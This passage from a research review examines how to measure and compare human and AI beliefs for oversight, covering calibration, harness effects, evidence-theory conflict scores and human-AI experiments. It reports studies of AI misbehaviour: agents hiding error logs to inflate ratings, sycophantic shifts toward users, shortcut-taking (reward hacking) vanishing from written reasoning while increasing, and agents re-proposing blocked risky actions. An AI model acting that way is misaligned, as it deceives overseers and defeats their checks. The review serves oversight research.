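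Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, extend this to conversations. They criticize the agreement theorems for treating the two parties as equals, when it is the human who is accountable for the decision and chooses whether to consult the AI system at all. Users define for themselves what counts as harm. They might say, for example, that the AI system must keep any answer that the person has proposed in two successive rounds. After T cases, the share with a violation is at most

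ε + (1 + η) / (ηT)

where η sets how fast the cutoffs adjust. The guarantee holds however the person behaves. But it counts violations as a share of all cases, which makes the complementarity requirement weak for a good overseer. If the overseer misses the truth on only 5% of nights, an AI system that never helps on those nights still meets a 5% target.

Fifty people tested the method, each completing 20 trials of counting shapes in a cluttered image. They saw the image for one second and gave a range of three numbers. An AI model working from a noisy copy of the image then gave its own set of numbers, and participants could revise their range. With one version of the model, participants whose first range included the right answer dropped it in 5.1% of trials when the model's set included it and in 35.3% when the set did not. With another version, participants whose first range missed the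 right answer added it in 35.8% of trials when the model's set included it and in 6.4% when the set did not.

Harder images may have misled both parties, so these gaps could overstate the influence of the AI system's sets. The comparison between versions is better evidence because each participant got one at random. Participants whose assistant had a 30% limit on harm gave up correct answers more often than those whose assistant had a 5% limit.

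## Studies of whether human and model beliefs can be measured

The formulas so far assume that both beliefs are known, but measuring them is harder than the examples suggest. Different ways of measuring a model's belief can give different probabilities for the same answer. People tend to be overconfident, and they often give a verdict rather than a probability. The AI system can also influence what the overseer believes, so the two may agree because the system flatters the overseer or hides something.

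### Four ways to read a model's confidence

| Method | How it works for the backup | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model writes "I am 90% sure that it is lost" | Only the model's text |
| Answer probability | Someone looks up the probability that the model gave the word "lost" before producing it | Access to the model's output probabilities |
| Consistency | The model answers 20 times and "lost" comes up 14 times, which gives 0.7 | Many runs |
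| Probe | A small classifier estimates from the network's internal activations whether the answer is right | Access to the activations, and a set of answers already marked right or wrong |

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these readings are not interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on another. It also notes that users see only the generated text. Most overseers therefore have to rely on the model's stated confidence, even when it is badly calibrated.

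According to *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), a model's answer probabilities match its accuracy fairly well on multiple-choice questions but deviate from it substantially in free-form answers. One reason is that different wordings of the same answer, such as "the backup is lost" and "last night's backup is gone", split its probability between them.

Two studies may also use the same name for different measures. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes its answer probability from the digits the model writes when it states its confidence. Its consistency score is the average stated confidence of the answers that agree, not the share of answers that agree. Both measures refine stated confidence, so they can't serve as independent checks on it.

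### How well the readings are calibrated

Stated confidence is usually too high. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a forecasting model's stated probabilities with those from a probe on 3,020 attempts at forecasting questions. Stated probabilities below 0.5 were nearly calibrated, but forecasts stated at 0.75 were right only 44% of the time, and those at 0.93 were right 70% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.093 for stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe.

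The probe was no better than stated confidence at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. Both gave a right forecast a higher score than a wrong one about 76% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The probe's advantage therefore came from better calibration, and a company with records of outcomes could get much of it by treating a stated 0.93 as 0.70. Rescaling would help less on questions from Al Jazeera, a source outside the model's training data, because the figure for stated confidence fell to 59% there.

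The gap between the readings is wider in other models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites an experiment in which probes scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on this measure, on items where stated confidence was close to chance. It also cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the internal signals for being right and for sounding confident lie at right angles, so either can change while the other stays the same.

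Small samples make it hard to rank the methods. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested three of them on the same 50 graduate-level science questions with GPT-4.1 mini, an older model. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for consistency, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability the model gave that its own answer was true. With 50 questions, a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value between about 0.03 and 0.54. Stated confidence was better than consistency for deciding which answers to withhold. On competition mathematics problems, the model gave a usable confidence figure in only 3 of 50 cases.

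Larger samples may not settle whether stated confidence or answer probabilities are the better measure. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons reached opposite conclusions, and shows that which measure does better can depend on the measuring procedure, even when the answers are identical.

Training can worsen or improve a model's calibration. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, can worsen calibration. The calibration training in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* cut the average gap for the consistency score from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on familiar kinds of task, and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones. Even after training, the model was about as badly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks as it had been on familiar ones before training.

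These errors affect any measure of disagreement. Suppose the backup is either intact or lost, the overseer gives "lost" a probability of 0.05, and the AI system's stated probability is 0.93. The conflict coefficient K is then 0.89. If past outcomes show that events the system rates at 0.93 happen only 70% of the time, correcting its probability to 0.70 lowers K to 0.68, although neither party has learned anything about the backup.

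### Whether these readings are beliefs

Some philosophers doubt that language models have beliefs. In 2024, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards for an internal state to count as a belief. It should be accurate and coherent, it should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it when it acts. The forecasting probe does well on accuracy. But a probe shows only that information is present in the network, and the model may not use it.

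An overseer can use a reading that predicts when the system is wrong without settling whether that reading is a belief. The standards of coherence and use still matter, because an overseer wants to know whether the system will act on the probability it reports.

### The same model in different software

An AI agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that shows the model its surroundings, carries out its commands and sometimes blocks them. *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (Yi and Song, 2027) tested whether changing only the harness changes what the model reports about its task. The study used eight coding tasks and six harnesses. A "raw" harness showed the model everything. The others summarized error messages, blocked risky actions, condensed the record of failed attempts, checked only some results, or skipped resource-intensive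 checks.

The model started from the same record each time, imagined up to eight further steps, and filled in a five-part report at each step. Yi and Song compared the final reports from two harnesses part by part and added up the differences using fixed weights. The last column gives the range of averages across the different lengths in a longer version with up to 20 imagined steps.

| Part of the report | How the distance works | Weight | Average distance |
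|---|---|---|---|
| State of the task | Average difference in progress, risk and recoverability | 0.30 | 0.08–0.14 |
| Failure mode | 0 if the label is the same, 1 if not | 0.15 | 0.33–0.58 |
| Constraints | 1 minus the share of listed constraints that both reports contain | 0.25 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Numeric forecasts | Average difference as a share of the possible range | 0.25 | 0.04–0.14 |
| Next action | 0 if the first eight tokens (words or parts of words) match, 1 if not | 0.05 | 1.00 |

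In the main experiment, the overall divergence from the raw harness was between 0.39 and 0.48. Constraints and actions contributed up to 0.30 of that and were almost as far apart as possible from the first step. This probably reflects wording more than belief, since "run a test restore first" and "first, run a test restore" count as completely different actions under the eight-token rule. When Yi and Song instead sorted actions into six broad categories, the disagreement was far below 1, at 0.28 in the quarter of pairs whose other beliefs differed least and 0.60 in the quarter whose other beliefs differed most.

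The remaining three parts are better evidence that beliefs changed. On a separate scale from 0 to 1, they differed by 0.13 to 0.26. The model's diagnosis changed most, naming a different kind of failure in a third to slightly over half of comparisons. Its numeric forecasts hardly changed.

Even these figures may be too high, since Yi and Song don't report how much two runs in the same harness differ. Their averages for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, are also inconsistent. The divergence between the raw harness and the one that summarized errors is about 0.61 in one table and 0.33 to 0.37 in others.

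When Yi and Song restored the full history of failures to the harness that had condensed it, its divergence from the raw harness on those three parts rose from 0.15 to 0.34. Missing information does not easily explain this rise, because the raw harness already showed everything, so restoring the history should have brought the reports closer together. The extra text may itself have changed the model's answers.

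Overseers should record which harness produced a reported belief and be careful when comparing figures across harnesses. Blocking an action also doesn't necessarily change the belief that led to it. On a set of command-line tasks, the model proposed the same class of risky action again within three steps of being blocked in 42 of 60 cases.

### What people report

People are often overconfident too. In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions and found that participants were wrong too often when they felt certain. Many were willing to bet money on their stated confidence. But in the same year, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that American weather forecasters' stated chances of rain closely matched how often it rained.

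Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right. An overseer who seldom orders a test restore gets far less feedback, so is probably more like the people answering quiz questions.

An overseer often gives a verdict without a probability. If the overseer chooses "lost" from three states, we know only that "lost" seemed at least as likely as each of the others, so its probability could be anywhere from one third to 1. Even if the AI system also answers "lost", with the probabilities from the backup example, Tessem's distance (the largest gap between their betting probabilities) could be anywhere from 0 to 0.57.

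A verdict about what to do is even less informative, because it also depends on the stakes. Under the company's 1% limit, "keep the originals" is the right verdict whether the overseer thinks the chance of a loss is 2% or 90%. Someone measuring the overseer's belief should therefore ask for a probability about the state of the backup before the overseer sees the AI system's figure.

### Turning an answer into a mass function

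Measures from evidence theory need mass functions. A party that gives a probability for every state has already supplied one, though a mass function of this kind can't represent ignorance.

If a party gives only one figure, someone must decide where to put the remaining mass. Suppose the AI system answers "lost" and such answers have been right 70% of the time. Then 0.7 belongs on lost and 0.3 on {intact, incomplete}, because in the other 30% of cases the backup was *not* lost. With Betty's report about the fallen limb, the remaining 0.1 went on the whole frame because her 0.9 was the chance that she was reliable, and her report could be true even if she was not. An accuracy of 70% already includes lucky answers, so putting the 0.3 on the whole frame would give "lost" a betting probability of 0.8, which is too high.

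Evidential deep learning trains a network to output the uncommitted weight itself. Murat Sensoy, Lance Kaplan and Melih Kandemir introduced this approach in 2018. For each of n states, the network outputs an amount of evidence e(s), which is zero or more. The masses are then

m(s) = e(s) / (E + n)

m(whole frame) = n / (E + n)

where E is the total evidence for all states. With three states and 27 units of evidence, all for "lost", the mass is 0.9 on lost and 0.1 on the whole frame. A network with no evidence outputs a vacuous belief. This is what an overseer would want from an AI system facing an unfamiliar storage failure.

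Critics argue that the evidence figures don't measure what the network has learned. Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman showed in 2022 that minimizing the usual kinds of training loss does not reward a network for representing its own ignorance faithfully. The training data give the right answer for each case but not how much evidence the network should report. In a common version of the method, a penalty on high evidence totals determines the amount instead. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the total settles at 1/λ, where λ is the penalty's strength. If λ is 1/27, the uncommitted weight for three states is 0.1 in every case, familiar or not, however much data the network was trained on.

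Maohao Shen and colleagues extended this criticism in 2024, concluding that these methods are better understood as detectors of unusual inputs. The methods could still warn an overseer, but their outputs are a poor basis for a formula such as Dempster's rule, which gives very different results for 0.1 and 0.01.

An overseer could also apply the same formulas to a model's repeated answers, counting each answer as one unit of evidence. If the model answers "lost" 20 times out of 20, the mass on lost is 0.87. At 200 out of 200 it rises to 0.99, although the model has examined nothing new. The uncommitted weight then measures how uncertain the overseer is about the model's opinion, not how uncertain the model is about the backup.

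### An overseer who sees only part of the work

So far the two beliefs have been separate things to measure. But an overseer's belief about an AI agent's work usually depends on what the agent leaves visible. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what happens when people in that position also train the system. In their model, the system sees the true sequence of events s, while the person sees only an observation o, such as a log file. The person forms a belief B(s | o) about what happened, and rates the work by its expected value under that belief:

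apparent value of o = Σ B(s | o) × (true value of s)

Training on these ratings rewards whatever *looks* best to the person. In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can add a command that hides error messages. When the log is empty, the person can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure.

The same thing could happen with the backup. Suppose a failed backup with a visible error is worth −5, a failed backup with a hidden error is worth −10 because nobody repairs it, and no attempt is worth 0. If the overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that a silent log hides a failure, they give a silent log an expected value of 0.2 × (−10) = −2. This is better than −5, so training favors hiding the error. Training would favor showing the error only if the overseer put the chance above 50%.

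Lang and colleagues prove that this is one of two general possibilities. Assume that each sequence of events always produces the same observation. If training on the person's ratings leads to behavior that is not truly the best, and the truly best behavior doesn't get the best ratings, the trained system must do at least one of the following, compared with the best behavior:

- *Deceptive inflation*: it makes the person overestimate its work more, and looks better as a result.
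- *Overjustification*: it makes the person underestimate its work less, but does worse work. An example is an agent that fills the log with unwanted detail to prove that it did the job.

Knowing the person's beliefs helps, but not always. In four small simulations, a learning method that accounted for the person's limited view found the best behavior in three, while the ordinary method found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. The simulations also used a formula to represent the person and gave the method that person's exact beliefs.

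Lang and Forré later replaced beliefs about whole sequences with beliefs about features, as in the formula for a verdict given earlier. Their model has four parts: a list of features, a rule for how strongly each feature is really present, a rule for how strongly the person believes it is present, and any limits on what the person might value. The model can be used to identify what can't be learned from a verdict. In one example, a person rates four pieces of code and doesn't notice that one contains a security vulnerability. Because the person believes the "vulnerability" feature has zero strength in all four, the ratings would be the same whether the person hates vulnerabilities or likes them. A system that learns from the ratings could end up rewarding vulnerabilities.

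Adding a fifth piece of code, in which the person notices a vulnerability, removes the ambiguity even though the earlier mistake remains. This works only if the learner knows what the person believed about each piece. For oversight, this suggests including some cases with known faults and asking people what they think each case contains, as well as whether they approve of it.

### Agreement through flattery or concealment

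Suppose an agent hides a failed backup from an overseer, who believes the backup is intact. If the agent still honestly reports a 0.9 chance that the backup is lost, a measure of disagreement will be high and the overseer can investigate. The measure fails if training has also shaped the report. Lang and colleagues leave out systems that tell people directly how their actions turned out, but the same incentive seems to apply to them, because the overseer may give a better rating to a system that says the backup is intact. If the system learns to say so, the two reported beliefs match and the measured disagreement is zero.

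Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that five AI assistants tended to shift their answers toward the user's stated views. They also found that people sometimes preferred a convincing, flattering answer over a correct one.

A model that shifts toward the overseer's view may be responding to evidence rather than flattering the overseer, since the agreement theorems require an ideal reasoner to move when the other party may know something. One way to tell the two apart is to give the model an opinion that carries no information, such as one chosen at random and labeled as such. A model that still moves toward it is not responding to evidence. A simpler method is to ask for the model's estimate before it sees the overseer's, and to use that first estimate.

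Many models work through a task in text before they answer, but this written reasoning can be an unreliable guide to what the model believes. In a training run at Google, a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as gaming the grading of a task, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

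If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The unmentioned ones would have risen from 11 to about 46, and the mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to about 80. An overseer who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while the behavior got worse.

This run was small and not part of any production model. But mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after the reasoning was hidden from the process that set the penalty. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

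The same problem would affect any measure of a model's belief that developers use as a training target, including stated confidence and probes. An overseer should therefore find out which measures influenced training, and keep at least one that did not. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not yet exist.

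## Tests of conflict as an error signal in sensors and models

Even with good measurements of both beliefs, an overseer would need to know whether a high conflict score indicates an error. Researchers can check this only where they know the truth. They have done so for a robot's sensors and inside neural networks, where some conflict scores detect errors better than simpler measures. Hardly anyone seems to have tested this for conflict between a person and a model.

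### A robot in three hallways

Carlson and Murphy ran the most direct test in *Use of Dempster-Shafer Conflict Metric to Detect Interpretation Inconsistency* (2012; the paper dates from 2005 but went online later). They examined whether a robot could detect that its map was wrong without access to the true layout.

The robot divided the floor into square cells about 10 cm wide. For each cell it kept a mass function over two states, occupied and empty, and combined it with each new reading. A sonar pulse that glances off a smooth wall may never return, in which case the robot records empty space where there is a wall. If a later pulse hits the wall squarely and bounces back, the new reading contradicts the map. Lasers have a similar problem with clean glass.

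An operator drove the robot six meters down the middle of three uncluttered hallways, five times each, while it recorded sonar and laser readings. Carlson and Murphy built a separate map from each sensor's readings on each run, so the 15 runs gave 30 experiments. They compared each map with the true layout at ten points along the run. A map's error was the sum of its differences from the true layout over all cells scanned so far.

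They tested 11 indicators that each summarized the conflict differently. Varying the thresholds for calling a cell suspect gave 355 variants. The table shows how five of the indicators correlated with map error.

| Indicator | What it looks for | Average correlation | Best correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Shafer's weight of conflict, added up over all readings | −0.47 | −0.46 |
| Maximum increase | The largest conflict from a single reading | −0.45 | −0.28 |
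| Increase frequency | The share of readings with conflict above a set size | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Area | Patches of neighboring cells with high total conflict | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Gambino | Sudden jumps in conflict in cells that seemed settled | 0.33 | 0.77 |

Maps with a higher running total of conflict tended to be more accurate, the opposite of what an error signal should show. Yet an earlier study by the same group, which used only sonar, had found a correlation of 0.92 between this total and map error. One possible reason is that a laser takes more readings than a sonar, so it accumulates more conflict even when its map is better. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because dividing the total by the rate of readings only moved the average correlation to −0.40. A conflict total that predicts errors for one AI system may therefore mislead an overseer about another.

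The best indicator uses a rule that Gambino, Ulivi and Vendittelli published in 1997. The rule counts a reading only if the cell already has a mass of at least 0.5 on "occupied" or on "empty", and the reading raises the mass on the empty set by at least 0.1. For the backup, a similar rule would count a new report that sharply contradicted a fairly firm belief, but not weeks of small differences.

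Carlson and Murphy then sorted the maps into accurate and inaccurate ones. At a threshold of 2, the Gambino indicator flagged nothing in any accurate map and missed 7% of the inaccurate ones. But they chose that threshold from 20 values using the same maps, and did not test it in a new hallway. The correlation of 0.77 was significant on an ordinary test, but not after correcting for 355 attempts. The area indicator's correlation of 0.68 was significant both ways.

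The setup may also have made the task easier. Carlson and Murphy expected sonar to work badly in all three hallways and the laser to work badly only in the one with large windows. If the maps turned out that way, someone who knew only which sensor had produced each map could have classified 25 of the 30 experiments correctly. Errors and jumps in conflict both accumulate as the robot scans more cells, so part of the correlation may reflect how far it had traveled.

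Every conflict in this study was between readings from the same sensor, never between sonar and laser. The closest parallel in oversight is an AI system that contradicts its own earlier report.

Carlson and Murphy warn that any such method is vulnerable when the sources fail under the same conditions. They thought this would rarely matter for a moving robot, whose surroundings keep changing, but might matter more when a system consults many websites. An overseer and an AI system that share a dashboard are closer to the second case. Carlson and Murphy also describe a sonar study from 2000 that used conflict to adjust the sensor model. The resulting map was more self-consistent but still did not match the real layout. An overseer and an AI system who revise their beliefs only to reduce their conflict could likewise agree more and still be wrong.

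### Conflict and ignorance in a model's last layer

More recent tests apply the theory to vision-language models, which answer questions about images and sometimes hallucinate, for instance by describing an object that is not there. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for signs of such errors in the network's last layer, where many internal features raise or lower the score of each possible next token.

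They treat each feature as a small piece of evidence for or against a token. Evidence of total weight e becomes a mass of 1 − exp(−e), and the rest goes on the whole frame. Suppose that only one token has any evidence, with a weight of 2 for it and 1 against it. The masses are then 0.86 for the token and 0.63 against it, and their product, 0.55, is the conflict. With many tokens, Huang and colleagues first combine all the evidence in favor and all the evidence against, and then calculate K between the two. Their ignorance score is

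ignorance = Σ exp(−e⁻), over all possible tokens

where e⁻ is the weight of evidence against a token. It is high when the network has little reason to rule anything out. Both scores are averages over the tokens in an answer.

Huang and colleagues tested the scores on four fairly small models and four kinds of difficult input. The table shows the AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher score than a right one. Random scores would give 0.5. Entropy is one of the five existing methods in the comparison, and measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

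| Input | Conflict | Ignorance | Entropy | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that invite hallucination | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.742 | 0.742 |
| Jailbreaks (attempts to elicit harmful content) | 0.757 | 0.665 | 0.722 | 0.752 |
| Images altered to fool the model | 0.836 | 0.861 | 0.674 | 0.717 |
| Images unlike the training data | 0.894 | 0.948 | 0.666 | 0.694 |

Conflict scored 0.812 on average and entropy 0.701, but nearly nine-tenths of the difference came from the last two rows. For hallucinations, the errors most like a false report about a backup, conflict scored only 0.019 higher.

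Some results in the last two rows are so good that they may reflect something other than error detection. The ignorance score reached 0.999 for two of the models on unfamiliar images. Both rows use yes-or-no questions. If most of the correct answers in a set are "no", any score that tends to be higher for the word "yes" will seem to detect errors.

The averages also hide large differences between models. For hallucinations, conflict beat entropy on three models but did much worse on InternVL2.5, scoring 0.611 against entropy's 0.755. On jailbreaks, conflict scored 0.535 for Qwen2.5-VL, close to chance, while entropy scored 0.757. An overseer would therefore have to test the conflict score on the model in use, and calculating it requires access to the network's internal values.

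Separating conflict from ignorance still seems useful because they call for different responses. An overseer might look for contradictions in the input when conflict is high and get more information when ignorance is high. Huang and colleagues found that conflict was the better signal for hallucinations, while ignorance was better for unfamiliar images. Telling the models to choose "None of the above" if unsure worked poorly, as the two models tested did so less than 5% of the time.

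### Contradictions between a model's answers

An overseer who sees only a model's text can compare several of its answers. Shi, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Inconsistency is Equal*, try to separate answers that contradict each other from answers that are merely worded at different levels of detail. Their method has four steps:

1. Blur the image slightly and reword the question, in ten different ways, and collect the ten answers.
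2. Use a language model to group answers that mean the same thing. The groups become the states in the frame of discernment.
3. Turn each answer into a mass function, based on how similar it is to the answers in each group. An answer that resembles several groups about equally puts more mass on the whole frame.
4. Calculate *belief divergence*, the sum of Jousselme's distances between the groups' average beliefs, and *belief conflict*, the average K between answers from different groups.

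The final score gives the two measures equal weight. Shi and colleagues compared it with eight existing methods on 13 models. One of the strongest was discrete semantic entropy, which also groups answers by meaning but looks only at how the answers are spread across the groups. These are the AUROCs averaged over the 13 models:

| Data set | Questions | New score | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
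| LLaVA-Bench | 60 | 0.657 | 0.634 |
| MM-Vet-V2 | 218 | 0.694 | 0.682 |
| VQA-RAD (medical images) | Over 3,500 | 0.652 | 0.642 |

The improvement is only one or two percentage points, and it is largest on the smallest data set, where chance affects results most. On MM-Vet-V2, the only data set where Shi and colleagues varied the weights of the score's two parts, divergence alone often did better than conflict (K) alone, though a mixture usually did best.

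Two pairs of answers illustrate the method. "Cut apple" and "wash banana" contradict each other, while "cut apple" and "process fruit" could both describe the same scene. Every existing method assigned higher uncertainty to the compatible pair, while the new score assigned higher uncertainty to the contradictory pair. This is encouraging, but it is a single constructed comparison. The method also has to treat the groups as mutually exclusive, although a person who cuts an apple *is* processing fruit. It distinguishes the two pairs only because similar answers spread their mass more widely, which lowers K.

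The same difficulty would arise if an agent reported one night that the backup was "lost" and another night that it was "not on the backup disk". Whether these reports conflict depends on whether a copy could be somewhere else. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) addresses part of this problem for models that answer questions from retrieved documents. It merges claims that mean the same thing before calculating conflict, so paraphrases do not count as disagreement. The remaining conflict helps determine whether the model answers directly, mentions the disagreement or declines to answer.

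Conflict can also mean that a case is ambiguous. *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026) compares disagreement between parts of a network with disagreement among the people who labeled its test data. The network's disagreement score was the mass on the whole frame under Yager's rule, which moves the conflicting mass there. The score's rank correlation with human disagreement was 0.28 on 10,000 images and 0.35 on 1,514 pairs of sentences. These correlations are modest, but they suggest that some high scores will come from cases on which careful people also disagree. Dempster's rule gave much smaller scores but ranked the images almost as well, with a correlation of 0.26.

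### Conflict between altered copies of an input

Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2025), in *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution*, also compare a network's responses to altered copies of the same input. They take a network trained by evidential deep learning, alter its input in small ways that shouldn't change the right answer, and measure two things. One is how much the evidence for each class varies between copies:

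variability = average over classes of (standard deviation of α) / (mean of α)

Here α is the evidence for the class plus 1. Suppose the evidence for "clot" is 20, 20 and 2 in three copies of a scan. The values of α are then 21, 21 and 3. Their mean is 15 and their standard deviation is 8.5, so the ratio for this class is 0.57. If the evidence were 20 in all three copies, the ratio would be zero. The other measure rises when the network outputs strong evidence for two classes in the same copy. When conflict is high, the method reduces all the evidence, which increases the uncommitted weight.

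The test was whether the network would then reject inputs it should not classify, such as a picture of a shoe given to a network trained on handwritten digits. Barker and colleagues report that, with the method, the network accepted up to about 55% fewer unfamiliar inputs and up to about 90% fewer deliberately altered ones, while accuracy on familiar inputs stayed high. These are the best results across many data sets, types of attack and uncertainty measures, so a typical gain is smaller. The results also fit the critics' view that evidential networks are better at spotting unusual inputs than at measuring how much they have learned.

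If the network misreads every altered copy of a scan in the same way, the variability is zero and the method misses the error. Such shared errors are more likely here than between an overseer and an AI system, because the same network processes every copy.

### How researchers usually test new fusion rules

Most papers that propose a new conflict measure or combination rule do not check whether conflict predicts errors. They typically present invented examples and measure how often the new rule classifies cases correctly in some small data sets. Li and colleagues' test of the fusion method they published with their conflict measure in 2026 is an example.

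They used 16 public data sets with between 63 and 1,000 cases each, on subjects such as medicine and geography. Three decision trees served as the sources of evidence. Each tree assigned masses to the possible classes, and each fusion rule combined them into an answer:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Yager's rule | 78.8% |
| Dubois and Prade's rule | 80.2% |
| Dempster's rule | 80.3% |
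| Murphy's averaging | 80.9% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 87.0% |

The four older rules score within about two points of one another, although they give completely different answers to Zadeh's example. The choice among them apparently matters little on ordinary data.

The new method's six-point lead is harder to interpret. The method first learns from past cases with known answers which trees to trust in which kinds of case, while the older rules treat all trees alike. Performance fell more when Li and colleagues removed this step than when they removed any other part. Much of the advantage may therefore come from a record of past errors rather than the new way of measuring conflict. An overseer could keep such a record without using evidence theory.

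The method also beat three popular machine-learning programs that combine many decision trees. But Li and colleagues limited those programs to three trees as well, and people normally use a hundred or more.

The test is weak evidence about oversight for other reasons too. The three trees learned from the same data, so they probably share errors. The list of classes was complete, so the test could not include an unforeseen outcome such as a backup encrypted with a lost key. Accuracy weights every mistake equally, so a rule could score well and still fail on the rare lost backup.

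### People as sources

Two human experts resemble an overseer and an AI system more closely than three decision trees do. Martin and Osswald (2008), in *Human Experts Fusion for Image Classification*, asked two experts to mark the types of seabed in 40 sonar images, choosing from seven classes such as rock, sand and silt. The experts also said whether they were sure, moderately sure or not sure. Martin and Osswald turned these levels into masses of 2/3, 1/2 and 1/3 and put the remainder on the whole frame.

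The total conflict (K) between the experts was 0.12, which is higher than it sounds because the masses limited how large K could be. Even if the experts had always been sure and had disagreed about every part of every image, K would have been only 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44. Conflict scores from people therefore depend heavily on how someone turns their words into numbers.

About 65% of the conflict came from cases in which one expert saw sand and the other saw silt, which differ only in brightness on a sonar image. The first expert said "sand" where the second said "silt" about twice as often as the reverse, so they may have used different brightness thresholds. Agreeing on a threshold could remove much of the conflict. Likewise, an overseer and an AI system that use "intact" in different senses could remove much of their conflict by agreeing on a definition.

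Martin and Osswald also compared PCR5 with Smets's rule. The two rules chose different classes in 16.4% of cases with seven classes and randomly generated opinions, but on only 0.47% of the image tiles with the real experts' opinions. Random opinions can make the choice of rule seem far more important than it is. Nobody knew what was on the seabed, so the study can't show whether either expert was wrong where they disagreed.

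The nearest study of a person and a model is *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026). Fifteen people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 recorded steps. The software estimated how trustworthy the chatbot was, using belief functions and PCR5, and how much the person trusted it, using subjective logic. Both scores ranged from 0 to 1. A gap between them above a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, counted as too much or too little trust.

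A researcher sometimes inserted flaws into the chatbot's answers without the participants' knowledge. In 16 of 25 such cases, the participant's trust score did not change. A standard warning to check the output also had little effect. When it appeared alone to people whom the system classed as trusting too much, their trust scores stayed the same in 21 of 26 steps.

These results suggest that people can miss errors even when a warning is on the screen, but they don't test conflict as an error signal. The two scores concern trust in the chatbot, not the facts of a hiring decision or a legal case. The trustworthiness score fell because the researcher who inserted a flaw recorded it, so the gap couldn't have revealed an error nobody knew about. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas for turning these records into masses were guesses made during piloting. The trustworthiness score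 started at 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general knowledge test, so every participant began the session classed as trusting the chatbot too little.

In a direct test, a person and a model would separately state their beliefs about the same cases, and someone would then establish the truth. To confirm a miss rate like the robot's 7% to within about five percentage points, researchers would need roughly 100 cases in which at least one party was wrong. If that happens one time in ten, they would have to check about 1,000 cases. They should also compare the conflict score with simpler warnings, such as the model's stated confidence or whether the two parties gave different answers. In the tests on vision-language models, the simpler measures were often nearly as good.

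## Experiments in which people face a disagreeing AI system

A reliable signal of error helps only if the overseer responds to it well. In many experiments, people see an AI system's answer, which may contradict their own, and then decide for themselves. On average, people with AI help do better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person and the AI system working alone. The most detailed of these experiments suggests that this is because people give the AI system's evidence too little weight and double-count evidence that both they and the system have seen.

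### Radiologists with and without AI predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists also saw an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI system had. The system was CheXpert, a neural network from 2019 that gives a probability for each of several medical conditions.

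The radiologists stated their probabilities on a slider, so the experiment recorded numerical beliefs from both them and the AI system about the same question. The main results cover two broad conditions, opaque areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so five experienced chest specialists estimated the probability of each condition for every patient. A condition counted as present if their average estimate was above 0.5. "Accuracy" here means agreement with this panel, but the main results also held under several other ways of deciding whether a condition was present.

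The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUROC, the chance that it rated a case with the condition above one without it, was 0.85. A formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' probabilities reached 0.88, so using both could have improved accuracy. But seeing the predictions did not significantly change the radiologists' average distance from the panel, although it shrank the average gap between their probabilities and the system's by 18.3%. They also took 4% longer when they saw the predictions. The clinical history, by contrast, brought them 4.0% closer to the panel.

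For a yes-or-no question, Tessem's distance, a standard measure of disagreement, is the gap between the two stated probabilities. Showing the AI system's predictions therefore reduced this distance without making the radiologists more accurate. This is another reason to ask for the overseer's probability before showing the system's.

The average combines effects in opposite directions. The predictions helped when the system was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped when the radiologist had been unsure, but did harm when the radiologist had been confident that the condition was absent. Overall, 48% of the radiologists improved.

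### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

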